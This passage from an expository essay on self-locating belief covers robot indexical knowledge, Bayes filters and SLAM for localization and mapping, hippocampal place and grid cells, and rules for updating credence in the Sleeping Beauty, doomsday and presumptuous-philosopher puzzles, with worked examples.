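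The example of the creature with eyes on stalks isn't convincing either. Ismael and Pollock say that the creature can't be wrong about where it is, because giving up that belief would undermine everything it had learned by sight. But they had already noted that perception only needs to locate things relative to "here", and that relating them to "I" is a convenience. So the creature can still believe that there is an apple in front of here and conclude that it is three feet behind here.

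Their case is stronger when they say that nothing in the robot's design settles whether "I" refers to its body, its computer or both together. They compare "I" to the pointer on a satellite navigation device, which we could take to stand for the device or for its location. But having several good candidates for what "I" refers to is different from having none. For most purposes it doesn't matter which we choose, since the robot's body and computer are both about a metre from the socket.

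Pollock and Ismael have each also defended a view on which people exist. In *Virtual Machines and the Mind/Body Problem*, Pollock (2005) begins with the windows on a computer screen. A window stays open when you turn the monitor off, and two monitors can show the same window, so it isn't the same thing as the pattern on a screen. It is still an ordinary thing, and it exists because a program is running. Pollock (2007) argues that a person likewise depends on a "cognitive virtual machine" running on the body. If so, a robot's builders may well have made something for "I" to refer to, although they installed only physical parts. Ismael says in her replies that "I" refers without any description, and that whatever is the subject of a thought about itself is a self.

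### What a robot must know to pick something up

Whatever "I" refers to, a designer still has to decide what information a robot needs for a given task. Lespérance and Levesque devised a logic for this, based on the observation that action generally requires indexical knowledge more than objective knowledge. Their earlier paper, *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans* (1990), gives the logic's definitions.

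They evaluate every statement at an index, which consists of a world, an agent and a time, like a centred world. The symbols "self" and "now" stand for the agent and the time in the index, and "here" means the position of self. The main definitions for a statement φ and a basic action δ are as follows:

- Know(φ) holds if φ is true at every index that, for all the agent knows, might be its own.
- Res(δ, φ) holds if the agent can physically do δ next, and φ is bound to be true afterwards.
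- Can(δ, φ) holds if the agent knows which action δ is and knows that Res(δ, φ).

For a plan with two steps, the agent must be able to use the first step to reach a situation in which it can achieve the goal with the second:

Can(δ₁ then δ₂, φ) = Can(δ₁, Can(δ₂, φ)).

The basic actions are things like sending a grasping signal to the hand, so an agent can know which action it is performing without knowing its own name. Robert Moore's earlier logic of ability required agents to know objectively who they were. Lespérance and Levesque show that such knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for ability. A robot called ROB may know that there is a block where ROB is and still not know that it can pick one up, because it may not know that it is ROB.

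Their example is a robot on a grid. It can step forward one square, turn, pick up or put down an object, and sense the shape of an object on its own square. Suppose its hand is empty and it knows there is a block on the square directly in front of it. It might be at (3, 5) facing north, with the block at (3, 6), or at (8, 2) facing west, with the block at (7, 2). It can't tell which, but stepping forward and picking up the block works in both cases. If it knew only that the block was at (3, 6), the same plan would work if the robot was at (3, 5) facing north, but fail if it was at (8, 2) facing west.

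Sometimes the robot doesn't need to know the block's exact relative position. If it knows that the block is either on its own square or on the next one, it can sense its own square and step forward only if the block isn't there. Lespérance and Levesque conclude that the robot only has to know some procedure that will take it to the object.

To use a map, though, the robot needs its absolute position. Suppose the map shows a charger at (9, 4), too far away to sense. The robot can work out how to get there only if it knows its own coordinates and which way it is facing. If the map also shows the grid's only pyramid at (3, 4), and the robot senses a pyramid on its own square, it can infer that here = (3, 4).

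The robot still has to find out which way it is facing, which it can do using two landmarks whose arrangement it knows. If the map shows the only cube at (4, 4), and the robot steps forward and senses a cube, it must be facing east, and five more steps will take it to the charger. This works because the map is complete and correct, and every step takes the robot exactly one square.

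## A robot that must find itself on a map while drawing it

Most robots can't work out where they are as neatly as one that senses a pyramid on a perfect grid, because their wheels slip and their sensors misread. They have to spread their credence over several places. A robot in an unfamiliar building also starts without a map. It has to draw one from what it senses, but it can put a door in the right place only if it knows where it was when it sensed the door.

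### Predict, then correct

When a robot already has a map, roboticists usually track its position with some version of the Bayes filter. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, derive it from two assumptions: the robot's next position depends only on its present position and its movement, and a reading depends only on where the robot is when it takes it. Write b(x) for the robot's credence that it is at x. After a movement u, the robot predicts where it is now:

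b_predicted(x) = sum over all x′ of P(x | x′, u) b(x′).

After a reading z, it corrects the prediction:

b_new(x) = P(z | x) b_predicted(x) / P(z).

Suppose a robot is in a circular corridor of five cells, with doors at cells 1, 2 and 4. Its sensor reports "door" with probability 0.8 at a door and 0.1 elsewhere. The robot starts with equal credence that it is in each cell. It reads "door", moves forward one cell and reads "door" again.

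| | Cell 1 (door) | Cell 2 (door) | Cell 3 | Cell 4 (door) | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| After the first "door" | 8/26 | 8/26 | 1/26 | 8/26 | 1/26 |
| After moving one cell on | 1/26 | 8/26 | 8/26 | 1/26 | 8/26 |
| After the second "door" | 1/12 | 2/3 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The first reading supports all three doors equally. The second favours cell 2, because only that cell's door comes straight after another door. The robot keeps some credence in the other cells because either reading may have been wrong. If the wheels also slipped one time in ten, leaving the robot where it was, its final credence in cell 2 would be only about 0.60.

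The correction step is ordinary conditionalization. The prediction step uses a model of how each movement changes the robot's position, so it can take a robot from certainty that it is in cell 1 to certainty that it is in cell 2. Conditionalization alone can't do this, as the example of Perry's professor showed. One could instead describe the whole filter as conditionalization on dated facts, such as the robot's position at step 7. The robot would then never have to give up a certainty, but it would have to know which step it had reached, and the filter is built on the assumption that it does.

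*Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 2011) describes a filter of this kind that ran on two museum tour-guide robots, Rhino in Bonn and Minerva in Washington. It divided the floor into squares 10 to 40 centimetres wide and the robot's heading into steps of 2 or 5 degrees. At the finest setting, a hall 30 metres square has 16.2 million possible combinations of position and heading. Crowds of visitors blocked the sensors, so the readings no longer depended only on where the robot was. The filter therefore used only the readings that had probably come from objects on the map.

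Because the filter can assign credence to many places at once, a robot can recover even if somebody carries it to another room. Roboticists call recovering from such a move the kidnapped robot problem, and the desert ants that ran past their own nest failed a version of it. The Kalman filter, which needs less computation, stores only a single best guess and a margin of error. Fox and colleagues say that robots using it typically can't work out where they are again once they are lost.

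### When the map is uncertain too

The robot's conclusion depends on its map as well as its readings. If the third door were at cell 5 instead of cell 4, the same two readings would leave it with credence 0.44 in each of cells 1 and 2, because both would then have a door just behind them.

Suppose the robot doesn't know which of these two maps is right, and starts with credence 1/2 in each. After the two readings, its credence in the second map is about 0.60, because that corridor has more places where one door follows another. Its credence that it is in cell 1 is about 0.30. If its position and the map were independent, its credence that it is in cell 1 and the first map is right would be 0.30 × 0.40, or 0.12. It is only 0.03, because to be in cell 1 on the first map, the robot must have come from cell 5, where its sensor reported a door that isn't there.

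When Ann couldn't tell which day it was, learning the day gave her no evidence about the boiler. But if this robot learned that it was in cell 1, its credence in the second map would rise to 0.89, so self-locating information would give it evidence about the building.

Roboticists call the general problem simultaneous localization and mapping, or SLAM. According to Carlone, Kim and colleagues' *SLAM Handbook*, Hugh Durrant-Whyte and John Leonard coined the name in 1995. Durrant-Whyte and Bailey (2006), in *Simultaneous Localization and Mapping*, trace the problem back to discussions at a 1986 conference in San Francisco. Over the next few years, researchers showed that a robot's errors about different landmarks are necessarily correlated. Tracking all these correlations looked like it would take too much computation, and most researchers expected the errors to grow without limit anyway. They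 therefore tried to minimise the correlations, and often worked on mapping and localization as separate problems. The breakthrough came when they realised that the errors shrink if the two are treated as a single problem, and that they shrink because of the correlations between landmarks.

Suppose a robot in a long hall typically misjudges its own position by a metre, while its rangefinder is accurate to ten centimetres. It measures the distance to each of two lamps further down the hall and marks them on its map. It can place each lamp only to within about a metre, because any error in its own position carries over to the lamp's. But that error is the same for both lamps, so it cancels out when the robot works out the distance between them, which it knows to within about 14 centimetres. If it later learns exactly where one lamp is, it can correct the other's position by the same amount without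 looking at it again.

Durrant-Whyte and Bailey compare the landmarks to points joined by springs, which grow stiffer as the robot makes more observations. In the limit the map becomes rigid, but the robot's initial uncertainty still restricts how precisely it can place the whole map. Researchers have proved this only for the simplest case, with linear equations and errors that follow a bell curve.

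### Splitting the problem by the robot's path

Since errors about the map and the robot's position are related, their joint probability isn't simply the probability of the position times the probability of the map. But it does split up if one considers the robot's whole path. For landmarks m₁ to m_N,

P(path, map | readings, movements) = P(path | readings, movements) × P(m₁ | path, readings) × … × P(m_N | path, readings).

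The formula assumes that the landmarks don't move and that the robot knows which landmark each reading comes from. The robot's estimates of the landmarks are independent before it has sighted anything. They stay independent if it makes every sighting from a known position, because each reading then changes only the estimate of the landmark sighted. In the example of the two lamps, only the robot's error about itself linked the errors in their estimates.

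The formula needs the path because the robot may have seen the landmarks from different places. Even if it knew exactly where it was now, it might not know where it was when it measured the distance to the lamps, and its errors about their positions would still be related.

An algorithm called FastSLAM makes use of this split. It keeps a collection of guesses, called particles, each consisting of one possible path and a map drawn on the assumption that this path is correct. Each time the robot moves and takes a reading, the algorithm does the following:

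1. It extends each path by a random step that fits the movement.
2. It updates the sighted landmark on each particle's map.
3. It weights each particle by how well that particle predicted the reading.
4. It draws a new collection at random, favouring particles with high weights.

A particle is much like a centred world, because it combines a possible layout of the building with a possible position for the robot in it.

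The older method keeps one estimate of everything and a table of how all the errors are related. With 1,000 landmarks on a flat floor, it must estimate 2,003 numbers, and the table has about four million entries. FastSLAM with 100 particles needs 100,000 separate landmark estimates, but each is tiny, and a sighting changes only one per particle. But every redraw discards some of the possible paths, along with part of what the robot knew about its past, so the results can get worse over time. Engineers still use the split, as in *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026), where each particle carries separate estimates of every landmark's position and of a yes-or-no property of that landmark.

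Both methods fit Ismael's claim that a flexible system stores self-locating and objective information separately. But when the map and the robot's position on it are both uncertain, the robot also has to store how errors in one are related to errors in the other, either in a table or by keeping many maps, each with its own path.

### Where the map's origin comes from

A robot that measures only distances and directions from itself can't tell where its map lies on the earth or which way is north. Suppose a lamp is three metres ahead of it and a door is two metres to its left. It could mark itself at (0, 0) facing north, the lamp at (0, 3) and the door at (−2, 0). It could equally mark itself at (10, 10) facing east, the lamp at (13, 10) and the door at (10, 12). Both maps fit every reading, and so does any map made by shifting or turning the whole drawing. If the robot has a single camera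 and no other source of distances, it can't tell the scale either.

Gammelli and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to fix the robot's first position by convention, typically at (0, 0). The map's origin is then whatever place was "here" when the robot started. The map is still objective, like the ship's list of landmarks relative to the home port. But if the robot restarts in another room, its new map will have a different origin, and it can't join the two maps until it finds something that appears on both. A satellite receiver would give it coordinates that other robots share, though these also depend on a convention, measuring longitude from Greenwich.

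Pose-graph SLAM, a common method, records the robot's successive positions and the measured displacements between them, and doesn't need to store landmarks. Each position the robot once registered as "here" becomes a dated entry, so the method's objective record consists entirely of old self-locating information.

Small errors build up along such a path. When the robot recognises a place it has visited before, it can add a link between the two visits and adjust the whole path to fit. This is called closing a loop, and it can remove most of the accumulated error. But if the robot has mistaken one corridor for another that looks the same, the false link can badly distort the rest of the path. Engineers therefore reduce the influence of links that fit poorly with the others.

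Durrant-Whyte and Bailey describe a test of SLAM by Paul Newman and colleagues. An operator who could not see the robot drove it through a building using only the map it was drawing. The robot then planned its own way back to a marked starting point and drove there without help. The operator had used the robot's position on the map as information about the robot, while the robot used it on the way back as information about itself.

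### Planning a route from an uncertain position

The ship's planner worked out a course from a map M, a position x and a goal g. A robot that may be in any of several places has no single x to give the planner. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, use the robot's credences about its position instead:

action = plan(M, b, g).

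Knowing its most likely position isn't always enough for a robot to choose what to do. For example, a robot may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. Its best move may be to look for a sign on the wall, but it would have no reason to do so if it assumed it was on the fourth floor.

Suppose a robot thinks it is in one of two identical rooms, and has credence p in the more likely one. Its charger is behind the left door in one room and the right door in the other, and choosing the wrong door costs L minutes. A sign that takes c minutes to reach shows which room it is in. If the robot guesses, it loses (1 − p)L minutes on average, so it should go to the sign if

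c < (1 − p)L.

If choosing the wrong door wastes 20 minutes and reading the sign takes two, the robot should read the sign when p is 0.5, because guessing would waste ten minutes on average. When p is 0.95, guessing would waste only one minute on average, so the robot should guess.

Kaelbling and colleagues don't distinguish between moving towards a goal and gathering information, because in general every action does some of both. In their example, a robot moves along a row of four cells. The third is the goal and the others look alike. A move succeeds nine times out of ten and otherwise goes the wrong way. The robot starts with equal credence in the three cells that aren't the goal. If it tries to go east twice and never sees the goal, its credence that it is in the easternmost cell rises to about 0.74, because it would probably have reached the goal by then if it had started in either of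 the other two.

Sailors have long made detours to find out where they are. In *Coastal Navigation* (1998), Roy, Burgard and colleagues note that ships without better tools often stay near the coast for this reason, and they apply the idea to robots. The robot Minerva used their method for two weeks in the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History, choosing routes by how much it could learn from its surroundings and how many people were likely to be in the way. In *Gaussian Belief Space Path Planning for Minimum Sensing Navigation* (2021), a simulated ship has to reach a goal out of sight of the coast. It can measure its position ten times more precisely where the coast is visible. If it sailed straight to the goal, its position would be too uncertain when it arrived, so the planner sends it towards the coast to take a precise reading shortly before it heads for the goal.

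To work this out, the planner needs an estimate of how uncertain the ship's position is and a map that shows where that uncertainty would shrink. It doesn't need the exact position. It would have no reason to make the detour if it had only a best guess of the position, and it couldn't choose where to go without the map.

Planning for every possible set of credences quickly becomes too much to compute. Roy and Thrun (1999), in *Coastal Navigation with Mobile Robots*, made the problem manageable by having robots plan with their position and one added quantity, their uncertainty. The robots reached their goals less uncertain of where they were, especially when their sensors worked poorly. In *Real-Time Planning Under Uncertainty for AUVs Using Virtual Maps* (2024), an underwater robot with sonar kept far better track of its position when it planned for uncertainty than when it took the shortest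 route.

### Place cells and grid cells

The mammalian brain also seems to combine a map with a record of the animal's position. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in the rat's hippocampus, now called place cells, that fire when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. In 2005, the laboratory of May-Britt and Edvard Moser described grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Each fires at many places, which form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Grid cells keep this pattern in the dark, which suggests they draw on the animal's own movements, as the desert ant's running vector does.

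Each head-direction cell fires when an animal faces a particular way in the room. If experimenters put a rat in a round enclosure with a single card on the wall and move the card a quarter of the way round between sessions, the locations where the rat's place cells fire usually rotate with the card. The rat therefore seems to orient its map by a landmark, much as a robot orients its map by an agreed starting direction.

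Other cells respond to where things are relative to the animal's body. In 2018, Cheng Wang, James Knierim and colleagues reported that some cells in the rat's lateral entorhinal cortex respond to the direction of walls and objects from the animal. An animal needs this kind of information as well as a map, because its eyes show that a wall is on its left, not that the wall is on the north side of the room.

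These findings fit Ismael's picture, but they don't show a map in one part of the brain and a dot in another. Each place cell is tied to a place, and which cells fire depends on where the animal is, so the same cells seem to carry both kinds of information. Ismael allows for this, since she doesn't require the model to be a separate part of the brain.

The brain can also represent places other than where the animal is. In 2025, Abraham Vollan, the Mosers and a colleague reported that the position signalled by a rat's grid cells and place cells sweeps outwards from the rat several times a second, first to one side and then to the other. The sweeps reach places where the rat has never been. This is like a navigator setting x to a point ahead of the ship. But the sweeps alternate so regularly that the rat may be using them to survey its surroundings, so they don't by themselves show that it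 is comparing routes.

*Generalized Simultaneous Localization and Mapping (G-SLAM) as unification framework* goes much further, arguing that evolution shaped the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex to solve the SLAM problem, and that people now use the same machinery for abstract thought. Much of this is speculative, as the paper acknowledges. It also points out that the brain's map stretches and shrinks around objects, depending on how much they matter to the animal. This can make the map's distances inaccurate, but it doesn't make the map depend on where the animal is standing.

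### Counting the same evidence twice

Any system that uses landmarks to correct its position has to allow for how it learned where they were. The robot in the hall placed its lamps on the map by measuring from its own position, which it knew only to within a metre. If its estimate of that position was 80 centimetres too far east, it placed the lamps 80 centimetres too far east as well. When it looks at a lamp again from the same spot and uses the lamp's position on the map to check its own, the two will agree, but the robot will have learned nothing new about where it is.

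A robot that treated the lamp's position as independent evidence would cut its estimate of its own error from a metre to about 71 centimetres after this second look. After ten looks it would put the error at about 7 centimetres, although the true error would be no smaller than before. FastSLAM avoids this mistake because every particle has placed the lamp relative to its own version of the robot's position. The particles therefore all predict the second reading equally well, and none gains weight.

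Storing the two positions in separate records therefore doesn't make them independent evidence. An architect's plan showing the lamp's exact position would be independent, because nobody used the robot's position to draw it. With the plan, a single look at the lamp would reduce the robot's error to about ten centimetres.

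## Sleeping Beauty and what an agent's location tells it about the world

The robot's filter moved its credences forward at every step, which conditionalization alone can't do. Before noon, Perry's professor has credence 0 that it is noon, so conditionalizing on "It is now noon" means dividing by 0. This leaves even his credences unrelated to the time undefined, such as his credence that lead has atomic number 82.

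In 1979 Lewis wrote that switching from worlds to centred worlds would change decision theory "very little". Philosophers have since proposed many ways to repair conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts these proposals into recentring, decentring and restriction. They give the same answer in everyday cases, but differ on whether an agent can learn something about the world just by learning its own location in it.

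### Keeping up with the clock

Suppose the professor looks at his watch at 11:30 and then dozes off, and the watch stops while he is asleep. He expected to wake at noon with probability 2/3 and at one o'clock with probability 1/3. When he wakes, he hears students in the corridor. He thinks the chance of hearing them is 1/4 at noon and 3/4 at one. How confident should he be that it is noon?

Recentring rules link beliefs that an agent would put into different words at different times. Under the rule that Namjoong Kim proposed in 2009, someone's credence on Thursday that it rained yesterday depends on her credence on Wednesday that it was raining that day. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Belief update*, describes a rule with two steps. The agent moves each possibility forward to the next moment at which information arrives, and then conditionalizes on that information. Schwarz writes this as

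P_new(A) = P_old(+A | +E),

where E is the new evidence and +A means that A will be true at the next moment when information arrives. For the professor, this gives

P_new(it is noon) = (2/3 × 1/4) / (2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 3/4) = 2/5.

The robot's filter did the same thing when it predicted its new position and then corrected the prediction with a reading.

Decentring rules deal with the world first and the agent's place in it afterwards. Joseph Halpern proposed one in 2005, based on a model he had developed with Mark Tuttle. Under Halpern's rule, the professor first conditionalizes on the objective part of what he has learned, that there are students in the corridor when he wakes from this nap. This gives him credence 2/5 in the worlds where he wakes at noon. He then divides the credence of each world among the moments in it that fit his evidence. Each world has only one such moment, so his credence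 that it is now noon is also 2/5.

In *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, Titelbaum (2008) keeps conditionalization but restricts its use. An agent may conditionalize between two times only if it loses no certainties between them. The professor therefore sets aside claims such as "It is now noon" and keeps tenseless ones such as "The nap ends at noon". Conditionalizing on the tenseless claim about the students gives him credence 2/5 that the nap ends at noon. Since he is certain that the nap has just ended, he can then give "It is now noon" the same credence.

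The rules agree because the professor wakes from this nap only once in any possible world. Finding out the time would also tell him when the nap ended, which is an objective fact. *Against Self-Location* (2024) calls such uncertainty "superficially" self-locating, because each time it might be belongs to a different possible world. Purely self-locating uncertainty, like that of Lewis's two gods, is about which of several places in the same world one occupies.

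Even for superficial uncertainty, it matters what determines how far the agent moves its beliefs forward in time. Schwarz gives the example of a patient whose doctors are about to put her in a coma. She is 90% confident that it will last a week and 10% confident that it will last a day. She also knows that, however long it lasts, she will wake feeling as though only a day or two has passed. The feeling is no evidence of the coma's length, so she should stay 90% confident that it lasted a week.

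Some recentring rules instead let the later feeling determine the shift. Suppose the feeling gives a shift of one day probability 0.90 and a shift of a week probability 0.01. A week-long coma then gets 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and a day-long coma gets 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.09. Once she rules out the moments at which she would still be asleep, she is about 91% confident that only a day has passed. Schwarz's rule avoids this result because it shifts her beliefs according to what she expected beforehand and treats the feeling as ordinary evidence.

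In *Dynamic rationality*, Schwarz says that his rule, which Christopher Meacham also reached, maximizes expected accuracy and protects an agent from series of bets that would guarantee a loss. He doubts that this has convinced anyone, because most philosophers he talks to think that beliefs should fit one's present evidence, and that past beliefs matter only as part of that evidence. He replies that if evidence meant present sensations, people would have to give up most of their beliefs about their surroundings whenever they closed their eyes. The example of the desert ant supports his reply, since the ant can find its nest only by updating the vector it already had.

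### The case for one third

The rules give different answers to a puzzle that *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) introduced to a wide philosophical audience. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes on Monday, not knowing what day it is, what should her credence be that the coin landed heads?

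Elga argues for 1/3. There are three situations Beauty might be in: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, because the two wakings feel the same and exactly the same objective claims are true on both. So

P(tails and Monday) = P(tails and Tuesday).

Now suppose she learns instead that it is Monday. The researchers wake her on Monday whatever happens, so they could leave the toss until Monday night. Beauty would then be thinking about a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, and her credence in heads should be 1/2. So

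P(heads and Monday) = P(tails and Monday).

The three credences are therefore equal, and each is 1/3. This matches the expected frequency of wakings that follow heads. If the researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times, they would wake Beauty about 1,500 times, and about 500 of those wakings would follow heads.

The obvious objection is that Beauty has learned nothing about the coin. She knew on Sunday that she would wake up, and she may even have known exactly what waking would be like. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle implies that if someone is certain she will have a particular credence tomorrow, and will neither learn anything nor suffer a mental mishap before then, she should have that credence today. On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, yet she is certain that it will be 1/3 on Monday.

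Elga accepts that the principle fails here. He says that on waking, Beauty starts to treat the day as relevant to the coin. Her credence in heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday. Since she is 2/3 confident that it is Monday, her overall credence is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3. Bradley Monton instead explains the failure as a loss of information, since Beauty knew what day it was on Sunday but doesn't when she wakes. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) discusses his explanation.

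*Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (2024) defends 1/3 by introducing an outsider, Prince Probability, who updates his credence in heads when he meets Beauty awake. Suppose he is equally likely to visit on Monday or Tuesday and doesn't know which day it is. Before he sees her, the four combinations of coin result and day are equally likely for him. Finding her awake rules out the combination of heads and Tuesday, so his credence in heads falls to 1/3. It would seem odd for Beauty to disagree with him when they have the same information about the experiment. But only the Prince could have found her asleep. Someone who thinks this difference matters can accept 1/3 for the Prince and still reject Elga's answer of 1/3 for Beauty.

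### The case for one half

Lewis replied to Elga in 2001 that Beauty's credence in heads should stay at 1/2 when she wakes. As Titelbaum sets out the argument, her credence was 1/2 on Sunday, only new relevant evidence should change it, and she has learned only that today is Monday or Tuesday, which Lewis held is irrelevant to how the coin landed. If she splits the remaining 1/2 equally between the two tails wakings, each gets 1/4.

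The difficulty comes when somebody tells her that it is Monday:

P(heads | Monday) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

If the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, Beauty is now 2/3 confident that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet will land heads. Normally this would be reasonable only for someone with evidence about how the toss will turn out, such as a reliable prophecy. Lewis has to say that learning it is Monday gives her such evidence. This is hard to believe, because she would be awake on Monday whether the coin lands heads or tails.

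Lewis and Elga disagree about what Beauty's credence in heads should be when she wakes, but both allow purely self-locating information to change her belief about an objective matter. As long as she has some credence that it is Tuesday, conditionalizing on "It is Monday" must raise her credence in heads, because she is woken on Tuesday only if the coin lands tails. For Elga it rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and for Lewis from 1/2 to 2/3.

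To keep her credence in heads at 1/2 throughout, Beauty needs a rule, such as Halpern's, that doesn't simply conditionalize on the day. Under Halpern's rule, learning that she is awake or that it is Monday doesn't change her credence in heads, because neither discovery rules out a world. Heads worlds and tails worlds both contain a waking like hers, and both contain a Monday waking. Halpern's rule implies what Titelbaum calls the Relevance-Limiting Thesis, that an agent who learns only self-locating information should never change an objective belief in response.

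Titelbaum attacks this thesis with a story he calls Technicolor Beauty. A friend on the research team rolls a die. If the result is odd, he puts red paper in Beauty's room on Monday and blue paper there on Tuesday. If it is even, he swaps the colours. Suppose Beauty wakes and sees red. She has learned that she is awake on the red day, which was certain if the coin landed tails but had only a probability of 1/2 if it landed heads. So

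P(heads | awake on the red day) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

Blue paper gives the same result. Titelbaum argues that if her credence in heads will be 1/3 whichever colour she sees, it should already be 1/3 before she looks. But Halpern's rule, which is designed to make her location irrelevant, gives 1/2 without the paper and 1/3 with it. Under this rule, other irrelevant details, such as a fly in the room or a researcher's cough, would also lower her credence in heads, unless she was certain the same thing would happen at her other waking.

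Lewis's followers can resist more easily by saying that Beauty learns that today's paper is red, which has a probability of 1/2 however the coin landed. Her credence in heads would then stay at 1/2 whatever the colour. But she has also learned an objective fact, that she is awake on the red day, and her Sunday credences imply that this fact favours tails. Lewis's followers have to explain why she shouldn't conditionalize on it in the usual way.

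Roger White pressed the opposite worry, that 1/3 is the right answer to a slightly different question. Suppose the device that wakes Beauty works only with probability c each time the researchers use it. The probability of heads, given that it wakes her at least once, is

c / (c + 1 − (1 − c)²) = 1 / (3 − c).

This probability is close to 1/3 when the device rarely works and rises to 1/2 when it always works. Elga's reasoning gives 1/3 for every value of c. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* replies that White has used the wrong evidence, because "I am awake now" isn't the same as "I wake at least once". This is correct, but White's opponents still have to show why the difference should affect the probability of heads.

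Schwarz's rule moves each possibility forward to the next moment when information arrives, so it needs an extra decision here. Schwarz argues that if the coin lands tails, Beauty's Sunday state effectively has two successors, one on Monday and one on Tuesday, because the drug returns her to the same starting point. He says every account he knows of how beliefs should divide in such cases leads to 1/2. But in *Belief update across fission*, Schwarz (2014) also argues that self-locating information can affect credences about the world, so he doesn't accept Halpern's strict separation.

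Betting arguments haven't settled the dispute. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2015) finds that a Beauty who answers 1/3 does better in some kinds of decision problem, but her advantage depends on how she makes decisions as well as on what she believes.

### Ten people or a thousand

The same question arises about people as about wakings. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, compare the main rules by how much each raises or lowers the probability of a possible world w. Let N(w) be the number of centres in w, and let N_E(w) be the number that fit the agent's evidence E. Under two of the rules, the new probability of w is proportional to the following:

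- Self-sampling: P(w) × N_E(w) / N(w)
- Self-indication: P(w) × N_E(w)

The agent then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the two assumptions. The self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were a random member of the observers in your world. The self-indication assumption is that your existence is evidence for worlds with more observers. Adding self-indication to self-sampling multiplies the weight of each world by N(w), which cancels self-sampling's division by N(w) and leaves a factor of N_E(w). Halpern's rule, which Meacham calls compartmentalized conditionalization, keeps the old weight of w if N_E(w) is at least 1 and sets it to zero otherwise.

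Suppose you have credence 1/2 that there will only ever be 10 people and credence 1/2 that there will be 1,000. You then learn that you are the seventh person to be born. Each world contains exactly one seventh person. Self-sampling therefore gives

P_new(10 people) = (1/2 × 1/10) / (1/2 × 1/10 + 1/2 × 1/1,000) = 100/101,

or about 0.99. It would be a remarkable coincidence, on this way of thinking, to be among the first seven of 1,000 people. With self-indication, both worlds keep equal weight, because each has one place that fits your evidence, and your credence is 1/2.

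If we treat each of Beauty's wakings as a centre, the same formulas give the answers to her problem:

| Rule | Heads, on waking | Heads, once she learns it is Monday | 10 people, before you learn your number | 10 people, once you learn you are seventh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.01 | 1/2 |
| Self-sampling | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.99 |
| Halpern's rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

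Elga's answers match self-indication, and Lewis's match self-sampling. On Lewis's view, learning that it is Monday favours heads for the same reason that being seventh favours the small world. In both cases the agent finds that it is early in a series that might have been longer.

Brandon Carter and John Leslie used reasoning like this in the doomsday argument. If humanity is going to last for a very long time and spread through space, people alive today are among the very first, so we should expect humanity to end sooner than we otherwise would. Isaacs and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a device has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all life in 2200. If it fails, humanity will last a billion years and colonize the universe, with a population billions of times larger than if it works. Self-sampling then makes it almost certain that the device will work, even though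 we know the objective chance and have no evidence of a fault in the physics.

Self-sampling also depends on who counts as an observer. Isaacs and colleagues ask whether pangolins, ant colonies or supercomputers do. The choice matters even for Beauty. The answer 1/2 in the table assumes that she counts only her wakings during the experiment. If she also counts k wakings from the rest of her life, which she can tell apart from these, her credence in heads becomes

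(k + 2) / (3k + 4).

This is 1/2 when k is 0, about 0.35 when k is 10, and almost 1/3 when k is 10,000. So self-sampling can support either side of the dispute, depending on which of her other mornings she includes. The other two rules avoid this problem because centres that don't fit the evidence don't affect their results.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Self-indication avoids the doomsday argument, but it strongly favours worlds with many observers. Bostrom illustrates this with physicists who have narrowed the possible theories of the universe to two. One implies a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times more. The theories are otherwise equally plausible, and the physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between them. A presumptuous philosopher tells them not to bother, because the larger universe is already a trillion times more likely. Even if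 the experiment produced a result a thousand times more probable in the smaller universe, the philosopher would still favour the larger one by a billion to one.

Being seventh cancelled this preference in the earlier example because each world had exactly one seventh person. The philosopher has no such number, so many more observers in the larger universe could have her evidence. If every observer had a birth number and she knew hers was seven, self-indication would leave the theories equally likely. The presumption therefore depends on her not knowing which observer she is.

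Isaacs and colleagues call the preference for huge worlds a major objection to self-indication, but not a decisive one. They find it fairly natural to think that the more people there are, the more likely you are to be one of them. White had called the picture behind this idea dubious. The picture is of a pool of possible people waiting for a place in the world, and nobody has given a good reason to believe in such a pool.

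Halpern's rule treats the two theories equally as long as each is certain to contain someone with the philosopher's evidence. But it seems to give the wrong odds in a simpler case, which Isaacs and colleagues adapt from Ruth Weintraub. Three people each see a coloured light. If a coin lands heads, one sees red and two see green; if tails, two see red and one sees green. It seems clear that someone who sees red should think tails twice as likely as heads. Halpern's rule leaves the odds even, because somebody sees red however the coin lands.

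Halpern's rule can also favour large worlds. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the world contains 10¹⁰⁰ universes, and otherwise it contains only one. You then read a 410-page history of the Napoleonic Wars. It is very unlikely that anybody in a single universe would read exactly those words, but much more likely that somebody in 10¹⁰⁰ universes would. Because the rule ignores which reader you are, reading the book makes you practically certain that there are many universes.

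### Life in this universe

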